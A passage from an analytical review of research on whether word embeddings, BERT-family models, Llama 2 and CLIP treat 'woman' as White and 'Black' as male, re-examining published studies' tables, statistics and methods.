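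The version of the paper in the December 2020 conference proceedings also contains a small error in its list of female words, which had "niece" instead of "aunt" and left out "grandmother". Lepori later corrected the list and recalculated every result for the female concept, which changed the values slightly but not the conclusions. The scores here are the corrected ones.

No one appears to have published a replication. It would not take much work, since the code and word lists are public and the missing comparisons need only a few more words.

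Researchers have questioned what similarity between vectors can show, however. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) found that tests based on cosine similarity gave less consistent results for BERT than a method that uses the model's own predictions in template sentences. RSA with Spearman distances differs from those tests in its details, but it also relies on how close vectors are.

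RSA can also mislead when a few features dominate the distances, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) showed with small neural networks. In a set of words that mixes first names, pronouns and countries, the type of word and its frequency could easily affect the distances more than race or gender does. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple linear networks, found that two networks can compute the same function even when the similarities between their internal vectors are quite different. RSA reliably indicated what a network computes only for types of solution whose constraints on the internal vectors allow just one pattern of similarities. Neither study concerns race or gender, but their findings make it risky to infer from distances between vectors how a model will interpret "a woman"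 in a sentence.

There is also little reason to assume that results from GloVe and BERT apply to today's models. Nayeem and Rafiei used a method related to RSA to compare how 17 recent models arrange 7,460 first names. Pairs of models from the same family averaged 0.69 and pairs from different families averaged 0.54, where 1 means identical arrangements. The comparison included only names that every model encodes as a single token, which excludes most of the rare names that caused problems in BERT.

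## Names, pronouns and blank-filling in BERT models

In *Interdependencies of Gender and Race in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Jiang and Fellbaum (2020) came to a conclusion similar to Lepori's (2020) by examining BERT's vectors for first names and pronouns. They argue that in BERT, "she" means White women and the typical Black person is a man. BERT represents Black women's names differently from the others, but this may only be because those names are too rare in its training text for it to learn much about them.

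### Directions for race and gender

Jiang and Fellbaum analyzed BERT's vectors for 52 names, 13 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. The calculation uses no information about race or gender, so if the first direction separates women's names from men's, gender must be a large part of how the vectors differ.

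Across all 52 names, the first direction separated Black names from White ones, apart from a few Black men's names. The second separated White women's names from White men's, but Black women's and Black men's names overlapped near the middle. When the researchers analyzed each race alone, the first direction split the White names cleanly by gender, but neither of the first two directions did so for the Black names.

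They then found a gender direction for the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her" in the same way and measured how closely it lined up with the directions from the names. In the table, gender directions run from male to female and race directions from White to Black.

| First direction | Second direction | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, from pronouns | Gender, from White names | 0.50 |
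| Gender, from pronouns | Gender, from Black names | −0.03 |
| Gender, from White names | Gender, from Black names | −0.02 |
| Race, from women's names | Race, from men's names | 0.55 |
| Gender, from pronouns | Race, from men's names | 0.04 |
| Gender, from pronouns | Race, from women's names | −0.15 |

This version of BERT has 768 dimensions, where the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.50 and 0.55 are far above chance. The step from "he" to "she" resembles the step from White men's names to White women's, and the step from White names to Black names is similar for women and men. The −0.15 is small but probably not due to chance. It means that the step from White women's names to Black women's names also leads slightly toward "he".

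Jiang and Fellbaum also placed the names along the pronoun direction. White people's names and Black men's names matched the expected pronouns, but Black women's names did not clearly match "she". They conclude that BERT's default race is White, so "she" means White women, and that its default gender is male, so the typical Black person is a man.

### Does "she" mean White women?

The −0.03 is weaker evidence than it looks. The table's "gender direction" for Black names is only the direction in which the 26 names vary most, and the researchers' plots show that it doesn't separate women's names from men's. The names might vary most in how common they are, for example, and still differ by gender in another direction. A fairer test would subtract the average vector for Black men's names from the average for Black women's names, then compare the result with the pronoun direction.

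The positions of the names along the pronoun direction don't have this problem, and they agree with the name check in Lepori's study, which BERT failed for Black names. So BERT seems to link Black women's names only weakly with femaleness.

That doesn't yet show that "she" means White women, because a model that hasn't learned that Lakisha is a woman's name will place it away from "she" even if its representation of "she" isn't tied to any race.

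The claim about Black men has even less support. The study doesn't test the word "Black" or any other gender-neutral term for Black people. Its evidence for a male default is the positions of names, mainly that Black women's names are closer to Black men's than to White women's. That shows only that the names differ more by race than by gender.

Jiang and Fellbaum find this dominance of race striking and connect it to sociological work on the central role of race in oppression. The choice of names may explain part of it. The lists come from a psychological test that used distinctively Black and distinctively White names, and most Black Americans have neither kind. Gaddis (2017) reports in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State from 1994 to 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than White mothers did. Many of the rest had names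 such as Ashley and Joshua, which are popular with both groups. Lists of such names would still differ by gender but much less by race.

Race matters less than gender in some newer models. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Across 300,000 responses, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and then race. The study measured which names the models chose, not how far apart the names' vectors are, so it doesn't contradict the BERT result. But it is a reason not to assume that race matters most in language models generally.

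### Rare names

BERT splits rare names into pieces. Wolfe and Caliskan found that it keeps 62% of White men's names whole, 56% of Black men's, 31% of White women's and 8% of Black women's. Their list contained just 37 Black women's names, so the 8% represents three names.

This could explain why Black men's names are associated with "he" while Black women's names aren't associated with "she". BERT's tokenizer keeps most of the men's names whole, and they appear often in its training data, so the model has had more chance to learn their gender.

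Another result from Wolfe and Caliskan supports this explanation. In BERT, more common women's names were more strongly associated with family words over career words, with a correlation of 0.55. BERT therefore seems to learn the usual associations of women's names when those names appear often in its training data, so rare names would end up less female. Two other language models, GPT-2 and T5, showed almost no such correlation.

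A model with little data on a name may also default to "he" because male pronouns are more common in its training text. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted pronouns in Wikipedia and a collection of books, the two sources of BERT's training text. About 35 million sentences contained "he", "him" or "his", and 18 million contained "she", "her" or "hers". This imbalance alone could lead BERT to associate Black women's names with "he", and it could do the same for any other rare women's names.

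But the rarity of Black women's names doesn't fully explain the race direction for women's names. Jiang and Fellbaum found that this direction was similar to the one for men's names, even though Black men's names are nearly as common as White men's in Wikipedia. If the direction for women's names reflected only rarity, the two should have had little in common.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether split names caused the racial differences in BERT. They trained it to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, put 686 different names into the questions, and recorded how often it chose wrong answers containing particular words. With the name Nichelle, for example, BERT chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers that contained "violent". The results for hundreds of words formed a profile of each name.

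Among names that BERT keeps whole, these profiles perfectly distinguished Black women's names from White women's, so splitting cannot be the only cause. Splitting also has an effect, because the profiles distinguished Black women's names that BERT keeps whole from those it splits into three pieces. However, An and Rudinger matched the names by number of pieces but not by frequency, so the Black women's whole names may still have been rarer than the White women's.

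GPT-2 would be a useful comparison because its tokenizer keeps 54% of the Black women's names on Wolfe and Caliskan's list as single tokens, but only 21% of the White women's names. This is despite the Black women's names being about half as common in a reconstruction of its training text. If Black women's names were still far from "she" in GPT-2, splitting names into several tokens would be an unlikely explanation.

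Newer models have mostly learned the gender of Black names. In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell women's names from men's by their vectors in Llama 2, a language model from 2023. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time for White names, 96.4% for Black names and 80.5% for Hispanic names. For Asian names, it scored 53.3%, no better than always guessing the more common gender.

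Part of the improvement may come from the method. A classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates women from men, while Jiang and Fellbaum looked only at the directions in which names vary most. BERT might do better on Black names with a classifier too.

Current models also recognize race from names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared models' guesses with the self-reported race of voters in Florida and North Carolina and found accuracy of up to 84.7%. A standard statistical method that uses surnames and addresses scored 68.2%.

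### What a "Black name" signals

Even if a model has learned names well, a test that uses them may measure something other than race. Gaddis asked 7,881 people in the United States which race or ethnicity they associated with a set of names. They identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names were typically given by less educated mothers, and 59.5% of the time when they were typically given by more educated mothers.

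About 92% of the New York children named DaQuan have Black mothers, as do about the same share of those named Jabari. But 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five more studies of how such names signal class as well as race.

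If the Black women's names on a list suggest poverty and the White women's names don't, the Black women's names' greater distance from "she" in BERT could reflect a middle-class default as easily as a White one. Crenshaw's argument was about both the class default and the racial one.

Some of the names in these tests are not very distinctive. Keisha is on Lepori's list, but only 56% of children with that name in the New York data have a Black mother. For Latoya, the figure is 84%.

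Gaddis also found that people recognized Black women's names as Black less often than Black men's (71.9% against 77.3%), with almost no such gap for White names. The difference remained after adjusting for the mothers' education, each name's popularity and the share of mothers who were Black. This fits the idea that people see Black women as less typical Black people, although the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

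Results may also depend on which list of names a researcher uses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared three established lists of Black and White names and found no name that appeared on all three for the same group. One list shared no Black names with the other two.

### Is poor learning a kind of default?

"Intersectional invisibility" is a reasonable description of how a model overlooks Black women when it has barely learned their names. This affects what the model infers about a woman named Lakisha, for example. Treating "woman" as White by default is a different problem, because it affects what the model infers about a woman whose name and race aren't given.

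Poor handling of rare names and a default to White are separate problems, and a model could have either one without the other. For example, it could handle every Black woman's name well and still represent an unnamed woman as White. The remedies differ as well, since a larger vocabulary that kept more names whole might help with "Lakisha" without changing how the model represents "a woman".

Poor learning of Black women's names and the default of reading "woman" as White share a cause. Writers mention fewer Black women, which partly explains why their names are rare in the training text and can also make a model more likely to assume that an unnamed woman is White. It still seems better to treat poor learning as a separate fault, because finding it doesn't show whether the model has this default.

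Comparing rare White women's names with equally rare Black women's names could separate the effects of rarity and race in BERT. If both groups are equally far from "she", rarity explains the result. If the White women's names are closer, race has an effect of its own. The reverse test, with common Black names, is also possible because An and Rudinger found 30 Black women's names that BERT keeps whole. The names would need careful matching, as in Nayeem and Rafiei's study of newer models, which used 200 pairs of whole and split names of similar length and frequency from the same race and gender group.

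### Removing gender from the vectors

Jiang and Fellbaum draw a practical warning from their results. A popular way to reduce gender bias in word vectors, proposed in 2016, is to find the direction from "he" to "she" and remove it from words that should be neutral, such as the names of jobs. If g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new vector for a word v is

v′ = v − (v · g) g

Suppose g is (1, 0), and White men's and White women's names are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The formula moves both to (0, 0), so the difference between them disappears. But if Black men's and Black women's names are at (0, −1) and (0, 1), the formula leaves the gap between them unchanged. It would also leave a job's gender associations unchanged if they ran along the second direction. Jiang and Fellbaum therefore warn that such methods may help the most marginalized people least.

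The warning is geometrically sound, but it assumes that BERT represents the gender of Black names in a direction other than he–she. If BERT has hardly learned the gender of those names, the method would miss little gender information, although stereotypes specific to Black women could remain.

The method also works poorly for everyone. Tan and Celis cite an earlier finding that it leaves most gender bias in place, because a word such as "receptionist" can become neutral relative to "he" and still be gendered relative to "captain".

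An and Rudinger rebalanced BERT's question-answering training data by copying examples with new names until every group appeared equally often, which made the data 16 times larger. BERT still treated the groups' names differently, so the differences probably come mainly from its original training on books and Wikipedia.

### Stereotypes of Black women

Several older studies, sometimes cited alongside the evidence on defaults, show that models contain stereotypes of Black women. Tan and Celis measured how much closer different groups' names were to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. In the large version of BERT, using one vector for each whole sentence, White men's names scored as more pleasant than Black women's by 1.68 standard deviations and than Black men's by 1.05, but no more pleasant than White women's. Across seven models, nine comparisons of White men with Black men were statistically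 significant, but only two comparisons of White men with White women were.

In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) developed a way to find words, such as "hair weaves", that GloVe vectors associate with Black women but not with Black people or women in general. The method was 84.7% accurate when they checked it against stereotypes that people had listed in an earlier survey, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. They then measured biases in BERT and three other models across thousands of sentences from Reddit, and found the strongest biases for groups such as Black women and Mexican American women.

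None of this tests for a default, because names such as Lakisha already signal race and gender, so the model doesn't have to fill in either. A model could be strongly biased against Black women's names and still represent "woman" as covering all races equally.

Strong stereotypes count slightly against the idea that Black women are invisible in these models, since a model has to learn something about a group to stereotype it. But rarity may also contribute to the stereotypes. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the rarer a non-White name was, the less pleasant its associations in BERT, with a correlation of 0.49. That correlation vanished when they used a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, so it is not very robust.

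### Filling in the blank

Researchers can avoid names by having a model fill in a missing word. *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* (Bao and Gries, 2024) used this method to test whether models associate Black people with masculinity and Asian people with femininity, as gendered race theory predicts. The study used 12 models from the BERT family, trained on various combinations of Wikipedia, books, news, Reddit and Twitter.

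The sentences had the form "Most ___ people are masculine", and each model gave the probability that the blank was "Asian" or "Black". Other versions began with "The" or with the blank itself, replaced "people" with "men" or "women", or used one of 11 other pairs of phrases, such as "are like men" and "are like women". For each word, the researchers calculated

log P(word | masculine sentence) − log P(word | feminine sentence)

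Taking the difference between two sentences matters because "Black" may be a more common word than "Asian". Suppose a model gives "Black" a probability of 6% in both the masculine and the feminine sentence, and "Asian" 1% in the masculine and 2% in the feminine. "Black" then scores 0 and "Asian" scores −0.69, so "Asian" scores as more feminine, even though "Black" is more likely in both sentences.

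The table shows the score for "Asian" minus the score for "Black", in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that "Asian" is less masculine.

| Sentences about | Asian minus Black | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.27 | −0.39 to −0.16 |
| Men | −0.46 | −0.57 to −0.34 |
| Women | 0.00 | −0.12 to 0.11 |

"Black" comes out as more masculine than "Asian" for people and for men, but not for women. The effects are small to moderate, and associating Black people with masculinity is not the same as assuming that a Black person is a man.

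The row for "people" offers a rough test of that assumption. If the models treated both "Black people" and "Asian people" as men, the result for people should be about the same as for men, −0.46. If they gave women and men equal weight, it should be about halfway between the other two rows, at −0.23. The actual figure is −0.27, much closer to the equal-weight prediction.

Gendered race theory predicts instead that the models read "Black people" as men and "Asian people" as women. Bao and Gries found that "Black" scored 0.14 higher in sentences about men than in sentences about women, and that the two races scored the same in sentences about women. Comparing Black men with Asian women therefore gives about −0.14, just outside the interval for people. An even mix of women and men fits best, although this comparison ignores the uncertainty in the other figures and assumes that scores from different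 sentences are comparable.

The scores may partly reflect what writers find worth mentioning rather than what they believe. On the same measure, Asian men score 0.31 lower on masculinity than Asian women, and probably no writer believes they are less masculine. More likely, people write "Asian men are feminine" to state or dispute a stereotype, but don't write "Asian women are feminine" because it is what readers expect. If so, the zero for women might mean only that few people compare how feminine Black and Asian women are.

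The study also has no White comparison, so it can't rule out that these 12 models treat "White" as equally masculine, or more so. Adding "White" as a third option for the blank would be a simple way to check, and the formula would partly correct for how rarely writers use that label.

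## Traits, jobs and the concept of a person in web-scale embeddings

Tests that use names depend on a few dozen words, many of them rare. Another way to look for defaults is to see which groups lie closest to ordinary adjectives and job titles. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues, 2024) did this with GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. It found that 59% of personality traits were closest to White men and 5% to Black women.

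This result mostly reflects two separate facts, that the traits lean male and that they lean White, so it supports the two-part claim less strongly than it appears to. In most of the embeddings the researchers tested, traits that lean Black are less male than traits that lean White.

### How the trait counts work

Charlesworth and colleagues call their procedure Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction. It has five steps:

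1. Choose the words. The main analysis uses 100 traits, half of them very positive and half very negative, and 12 words for each group.
2. Compute each trait's average cosine similarity with each group's words.
3. Subtract one average from the other. A trait's race score is its similarity to the White words minus its similarity to the Black words, and its gender score is its similarity to words for men minus its similarity to words for women.
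4. Plot each trait on a graph, with race on one axis and gender on the other.
5. Count the traits in each quarter of the graph and compare their qualities, such as how positive they are.

Suppose "kind" has an average similarity of 0.20 with the White words, 0.15 with the Black words, 0.22 with words for men and 0.25 with words for women. Its race score is +0.05 and its gender score is −0.03, so it counts as a White women's trait. It would still count as one with a race score of +0.001, because only the sign of each score matters.

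The race words include nationalities, and the researchers used "American" because earlier work found that people tend to equate it with White. This choice builds part of the default into the measure, since writers also use "American" in text about Black Americans. But the overall pattern held when the researchers cut each group's list to four words, used up to 300 traits, or replaced the traits with nouns or verbs.

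### Where the 59% and 5% come from

In the Common Crawl vectors, 65 of the 100 traits lean male and 89 lean White. White men get 59 of the traits and Black women get 5, compared with about 58 (65% of 89) and 4 (35% of 11) if the two leanings were independent.

So the main result is almost exactly what separate leanings by race and by gender would produce. This is compatible with intersectional invisibility, which gives androcentrism and ethnocentrism as separate causes. But we learn almost nothing about Black women from the count that we couldn't learn from the separate race and gender scores.

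### Six sets of embeddings

Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the count with two other sets of static vectors, one from GloVe and one from fastText, a close relative of word2vec. They describe both sets as trained on Wikipedia. They also extracted vectors from BERT in three ways. Two used sentences such as "This is a rich African American woman": one took the vector for the first piece of each group word, and the other averaged the vectors for all its pieces. The third used the group words without a sentence.

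The table gives the percentage of traits that fell to each group.

| Embeddings | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 59 | 6 | 30 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46 | 10 | 21 | 23 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40 | 15 | 24 | 21 |
| BERT, first pieces | 26 | 7 | 61 | 6 |
| BERT, all pieces | 35 | 2 | 56 | 7 |
| BERT, no sentence | 27 | 9 | 45 | 19 |

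Testing the claim requires the share of female-leaning traits that also lean White, for "woman", and the share of Black-leaning traits that also lean male, for "Black". The figures above don't give these shares directly, so the next table lists both, calculated from the counts above, with a comparison share for each.

| Embeddings | White share of female-leaning traits | White share of male-leaning traits | Male share of Black-leaning traits | Male share of White-leaning traits |
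|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 86% | 91% | 55% | 66% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 48% | 82% | 30% | 69% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 53% | 73% | 42% | 63% |
| BERT, first pieces | 91% | 79% | 54% | 30% |
| BERT, all pieces | 89% | 95% | 22% | 38% |
| BERT, no sentence | 70% | 75% | 32% | 38% |

Female-leaning traits mostly lean White in the Common Crawl vectors and in BERT, but they split about evenly in the two sets from Wikipedia. Population figures don't help in judging these shares, which count adjectives rather than people. A more useful comparison is with male-leaning traits, which lean White more often than female-leaning traits do in five of the six sets, so the association with Whiteness is not specific to women.

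The results for "Black" are worse for the claim. Most Black-leaning traits lean male in only two of the six sets, and by narrow majorities (6 of 11 traits and 7 of 13). In the other four, most lean female. White-leaning traits lean more male than Black-leaning traits in five of the six sets, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

The comparisons for "woman" and "Black" are mathematically the same test. With only two races and two genders, if White-leaning traits are more male than Black-leaning ones, then male-leaning traits must also be more White than female-leaning ones. The five-to-one result therefore counts only once as evidence against the claim. "Woman" could be mostly White without "Black" being mostly male, but in any table of this kind, "woman" is more White than "man" exactly when "Black" is more male than "White".

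Most of the differences are also small enough to be due to chance. In a chi-squared test, only the two Wikipedia sets show a reliable association between race and gender (p < .001 for GloVe and about .04 for fastText), and both go against the claim. The one BERT result that favors the claim has a p-value of about .09. The test makes the associations look more reliable than they are, because it treats each trait as independent evidence, and words such as "friendly" and "warm" are related.

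The 55% for Common Crawl is especially fragile because so few traits lean Black. The published table has 59 traits for White men and 6 for Black men, but its caption gives 62 and 3. If the caption were right, the male share of Black-leaning traits would be 38%.

The result for Wikipedia GloVe is surprising because these are probably the same public vectors in which Lepori found support for both halves of the claim. Charlesworth and colleagues used race labels instead of names, and the vectors for labels also reflect their use in phrases like "Black woman". That could explain the disagreement, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

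The male default for traits in the static vectors does not carry over to BERT, where about two thirds of the traits lean female and White women have the most traits. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT highlights unexpected combinations of high and low status, such as "White woman" or "rich woman", because it processes the labels together. In two of the three versions, however, Black-leaning traits also lean female, so a general female lean would be a simpler explanation for those two.

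The researchers also counted traits by class, which matters because the standard victims of discrimination that Crenshaw described were also middle-class. In the Common Crawl vectors, 18% of traits were associated with rich women and 17% with poor women, so there is no sign that "woman" is read as rich. Traits that lean Black split about evenly between rich and poor in these vectors, but in the other five sets at least three times as many lean poor as rich. This does not fit well with the idea that the default Black person is otherwise privileged, though "rich" is not the same as middle-class.

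### The zero point and word frequency

A trait counts as White if its race score is above zero, but a score of zero is not necessarily neutral. If the White words are closer than the Black words to adjectives in general, nearly every trait will count as White.

When Charlesworth and colleagues compare the qualities of the traits, they rescale each group's similarity scores to have the same average and spread so that each quarter contains enough traits. This moves the zero point and makes the four counts roughly equal. The dominance of White men in the counts therefore depends on where the researchers set the zero point.

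After this adjustment, 56% of White men's traits in the Common Crawl vectors are positive, compared with 50% of White women's, 48% of Black women's and 43% of Black men's. The lower share for Black men than for Black women fits the intersectional invisibility hypothesis, which suggests that people who are hostile to Black people mainly have Black men in mind. But each group has only about 25 traits, so the five-point gap between Black women and Black men is about one trait.

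The trait words also differ in frequency. Those in White men's quarter typically appear about 14,000 times per billion words, and those in Black women's about 2,600 times. The researchers take this as evidence that people describe powerful groups with everyday words and other groups with more unusual ones.

But Valentini and colleagues found that GloVe tends to give common words male scores even in shuffled text. They suspect this happens because male words are more common than female ones. In the Wikipedia text they used, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

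*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics* (2022) varied how often "he" appeared while keeping "she" almost constant. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" could look more female than "hostess". In other conditions, "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler". A word's gender score can therefore change sign even when people use the word in the same way.

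Neither of these studies tested race, but the same problem could affect the race scores if the White words are more common than the Black ones. One check would be to repeat the trait counts with pointwise mutual information. Valentini and colleagues found that a gender measure based on it leaned slightly male at every frequency but did not clearly depend on how common a word was. But this check would miss indirect associations.

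### Why crossing two axes is indirect evidence

The procedure scores each trait separately for race and for gender and never compares it with "Black woman", so even if those scores were perfect, the counts would not show which traits a text associates with Black women.

Suppose a text mentions 70 White women, 30 Black women, 70 White men and 30 Black men, and describes only 14 of the White women and nine of the Black men as stubborn. "Stubborn" applies to 14% of the women and 9% of the men, so it leans female. It applies to 15% of the Black people (nine of 60) and 10% of the White people (14 of 140), so it also leans Black. The procedure would therefore count "stubborn" as a Black women's trait, although the text never describes a Black woman that way.

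The BERT version could avoid this problem because its sentences name race and gender together. But the researchers compute a trait's race score by averaging the difference between White and Black over women and men, which hides whether that difference is the same for both. They could instead report it separately for women and men.

Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing separate axes may be a poor fit for theories in which combined identities have meanings of their own. They reply that static vectors and BERT gave broadly similar results. But the results were not very similar for race and gender together, where White men have the most traits in all three static sets and White women have the most in all three BERT sets.

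The researchers could test the two-part claim more directly without using traits. They could check whether the words for women have a higher race score than the words for men, and likewise compare the gender scores of the Black and White words. The zero point would matter less, because each test compares two scores on the same axis.

### Jobs in text and in the labor force

Jobs have an advantage over traits because government statistics show who does them, while no equivalent record exists for traits such as kindness. Charlesworth and colleagues applied their procedure to 143 occupations and compared the results with US labor statistics for 2022.

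| Group | Share of jobs in labor statistics | Share of jobs in Common Crawl GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 48% | 59% |
| Black men | 10% | 12% |
| White women | 37% | 20% |
| Black women | 5% | 9% |

White women are the only group with a smaller share of jobs in the vectors than in the labor statistics, and Black women have a larger share. One would not expect this if the vectors represented women as White and underrepresented Black women in particular. Of the jobs that lean female, 88% lean White in the statistics but 69% do in the vectors. Of the jobs that lean Black, 67% lean male in the statistics and 57% do in the vectors.

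Both differences conflict with the two-part claim, but the comparison is rough. The researchers counted a job as White only if White workers' share of it exceeded Black workers' share by more than 50 percentage points, so a job with 65% White and 20% Black workers would count as Black. A different cutoff would change the figures from the labor statistics, and the figures from the vectors depend on the zero points of the two scores. The overall difference between the two columns also falls just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

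Totals can be similar even when many individual jobs are misplaced. The vectors put 57% of the occupations in the right combination of race and gender. They wrongly placed judges, accountants and bartenders with White men, although women hold a small majority of these jobs and the labor statistics put the jobs with White women. When the researchers kept only jobs with a clear majority in the statistics, such as those with fewer than 30% or more than 70% women, accuracy rose to 69%.

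Charlesworth and colleagues report that the 57% match rate is not significantly better than chance. Their test statistic corresponds to a chance rate of 50%, which is too high for four groups. If someone shuffled the jobs among groups of these sizes, only about 37% would match. The vectors therefore seem to contain more information about individual jobs than the researchers concluded. That makes the method more credible as a measure of who does which job, but doesn't show whether the method can detect a default. A model could encode that most nurses are women and most pilots are White men without having a default for a woman whose job and race are unspecified.

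### "Person" and men

A male reading of "Black person" might come from the word "person". Bailey and colleagues tested whether "person" is itself associated more with men than with women, using fastText vectors trained on more than 630 billion words from Common Crawl. They compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 36 words for men and 38 for women.

The words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women, by an average cosine of 0.017. This gap is small in absolute terms, but cosines between these words don't vary much, so it equals about half a standard deviation (0.465). The words people use to describe one another also leaned male, by 0.29 standard deviations for a list of 538 traits and 0.26 for 252 verbs. The traits in Common Crawl GloVe lean male as well.

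Words for women were closer to traits that people consider typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits they consider typical of men, such as "brave". Words for men were about equally close to both. One would expect this pattern if "man" can stand for people in general while "woman" names a special kind of person.

Bailey and colleagues point out that the usual tests of bias cannot detect this pattern, because they subtract one similarity from another. Suppose words for men have a similarity of 0.20 with both "brave" and "compassionate", while words for women have 0.16 with "brave" and 0.19 with "compassionate". After subtraction, "brave" scores 0.03 more male than "compassionate", but the whole difference comes from the words for women. The race scores of Charlesworth and colleagues have the same weakness. A trait may score as White because it is unusually close to White words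 or unusually far from Black ones.

The male lean of "person" also appeared in GloVe vectors and in vectors trained on biomedical text, and it remained after the researchers removed words such as "he" and "man", which writers sometimes use for people of either gender.

Their check on word frequency is less convincing. They found no significant difference in frequency between the words for men and the words for women, but a comparison of fewer than 40 words on each side could easily miss a large difference because the frequencies of such words vary so much. In Wikipedia, "her" appears 3.7 million times and "hers" fewer than 6,000. Bailey and colleagues add that less precise vectors for women's words would not systematically push "person" toward men. But GloVe and word2vec both showed this kind of systematic effect in the experiments with shuffled text, so frequency could still account for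 part of the gap.

The study did not compare "Black person" with "White person", so it cannot show a male default specific to Black people. It lists race as a subject for future research.

### A White default for women, men and people

*Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024) extended the approach to race, again with vectors trained on Common Crawl. It found that the concepts "person", "woman" and "man" were all more strongly associated with White people. This is more direct evidence about "woman" than the trait counts, because it concerns the associations of the word itself rather than those of adjectives that lean female.

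The racial groups named in its summary of results are White, Hispanic and Asian. The summary therefore supports the idea that "woman" is closer to White women than to Hispanic or Asian women, but leaves open how "woman" relates to Black women, the subject of the original argument. Since "man" and "person" were also closer to White people, the finding points to a general White default. Intersectional invisibility predicts this default, while the result fits less well with gendered race theory, in which the most typical woman is Asian.

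The study also found that "person" was closer to men than to women, and that "woman" was more strongly tied to women than "man" was to men. Both tendencies were weaker for Asian people than for White or Hispanic people. Gendered race theory would roughly predict a weaker male bias for Asian people, but poor data could produce the same result in any test that relies on first names. If a model hasn't learned which Asian names are male, as Llama 2 apparently had not, it cannot place "person" closer to those names than to female ones.

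## What image models match to or draw for unspecified people

A picture of "a person" has to show some skin color and usually an apparent gender, so defaults are easier to see in images than in text. In a 2026 audit, most image generators drew mainly White people but differed in which gender they drew. One commercial system drew a woman 94% of the time, and a rival drew a man 71% of the time. Four of the open models drew a fair number of Black people, most of them men.

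### Which faces are just "a person"

OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned pictures from the internet to turn images and text into vectors in the same space. CLIP scores how well a caption fits a picture by the cosine similarity between their vectors.

In 2022, Wolfe and Caliskan used these scores to test CLIP for markedness. For each photograph of a face, they checked whether "a photo of a person" scored higher than a caption that also named the person's race or gender. The plain caption scored higher more often for White people than for others, and more often for men than for women.

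*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on three sets of faces. FairFace and UTKFace contain real photographs. CausalFace contains 18,000 synthetic faces in which race, gender, age, expression and lighting vary independently, so a difference between groups can't come from one group smiling more, for example. The table shows how often the plain caption won.

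| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51% | 54% | 33% |
| Black | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| Asian | Under 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Men | 3% | 0% | 21% |
| Women | 7% | 0% | 12% |

The racial gap is large in all three sets. But CLIP matched even White faces to the plain caption only a third to a half of the time, so Whiteness is a default only relative to other races. There is no consistent male default, since CLIP chose the plain caption more often for men in UTKFace, more often for women in CausalFace, and never for either in FairFace.

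The test may also reflect how people write captions more than which group CLIP associates with "a person". US writers usually leave White people's race unstated, as Cheng and colleagues note, so few of CLIP's training captions contain "White person". That alone could make the phrase match White faces poorly.

Another comparison measured how close CLIP places faces to the text "a photo of a person". Among the synthetic faces, Asian women's were the closest and Black men's the farthest. If CLIP's typical person were a White man, White men's faces should have been the closest.

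This ranking has a weakness similar to the problem with common and rare names in GloVe. In all three sets, Asian faces also scored highest, followed by White and then Black faces, on captions with positive adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent". Some faces may fit any caption about people better than others do.

Neither comparison tests whether "woman" is read as White and "Black" as male. To test the first part with CLIP, researchers could check whether "a photo of a woman" matches White women's faces better than "a photo of a White woman" does more often than it matches Black women's faces better than "a photo of a Black woman" does. To test the second, they could compare how well Black faces match "a photo of a Black person" and captions that say "man" or "woman", then do the same for White faces.

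CLIP treats Black women's faces differently from those of other groups. Hausladen and colleagues found that its scores for them changed unusually sharply with facial expression. Of the six combinations of race and gender, Black women matched words for competence least well when frowning and best when smiling.

CLIP also seems to associate "American" with being White. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes another study by Wolfe and Caliskan, in which a question-answering system built on CLIP identified 97% of White people in photographs as American but only 3% of Asian people. In the same study, an image generator guided by CLIP was given photographs and the prompt "an American person", and it lightened the skin of people of every race. These results support using "American" as a stand-in for White, as Charlesworth and colleagues did in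 their trait study.

### Stable Diffusion in 2023

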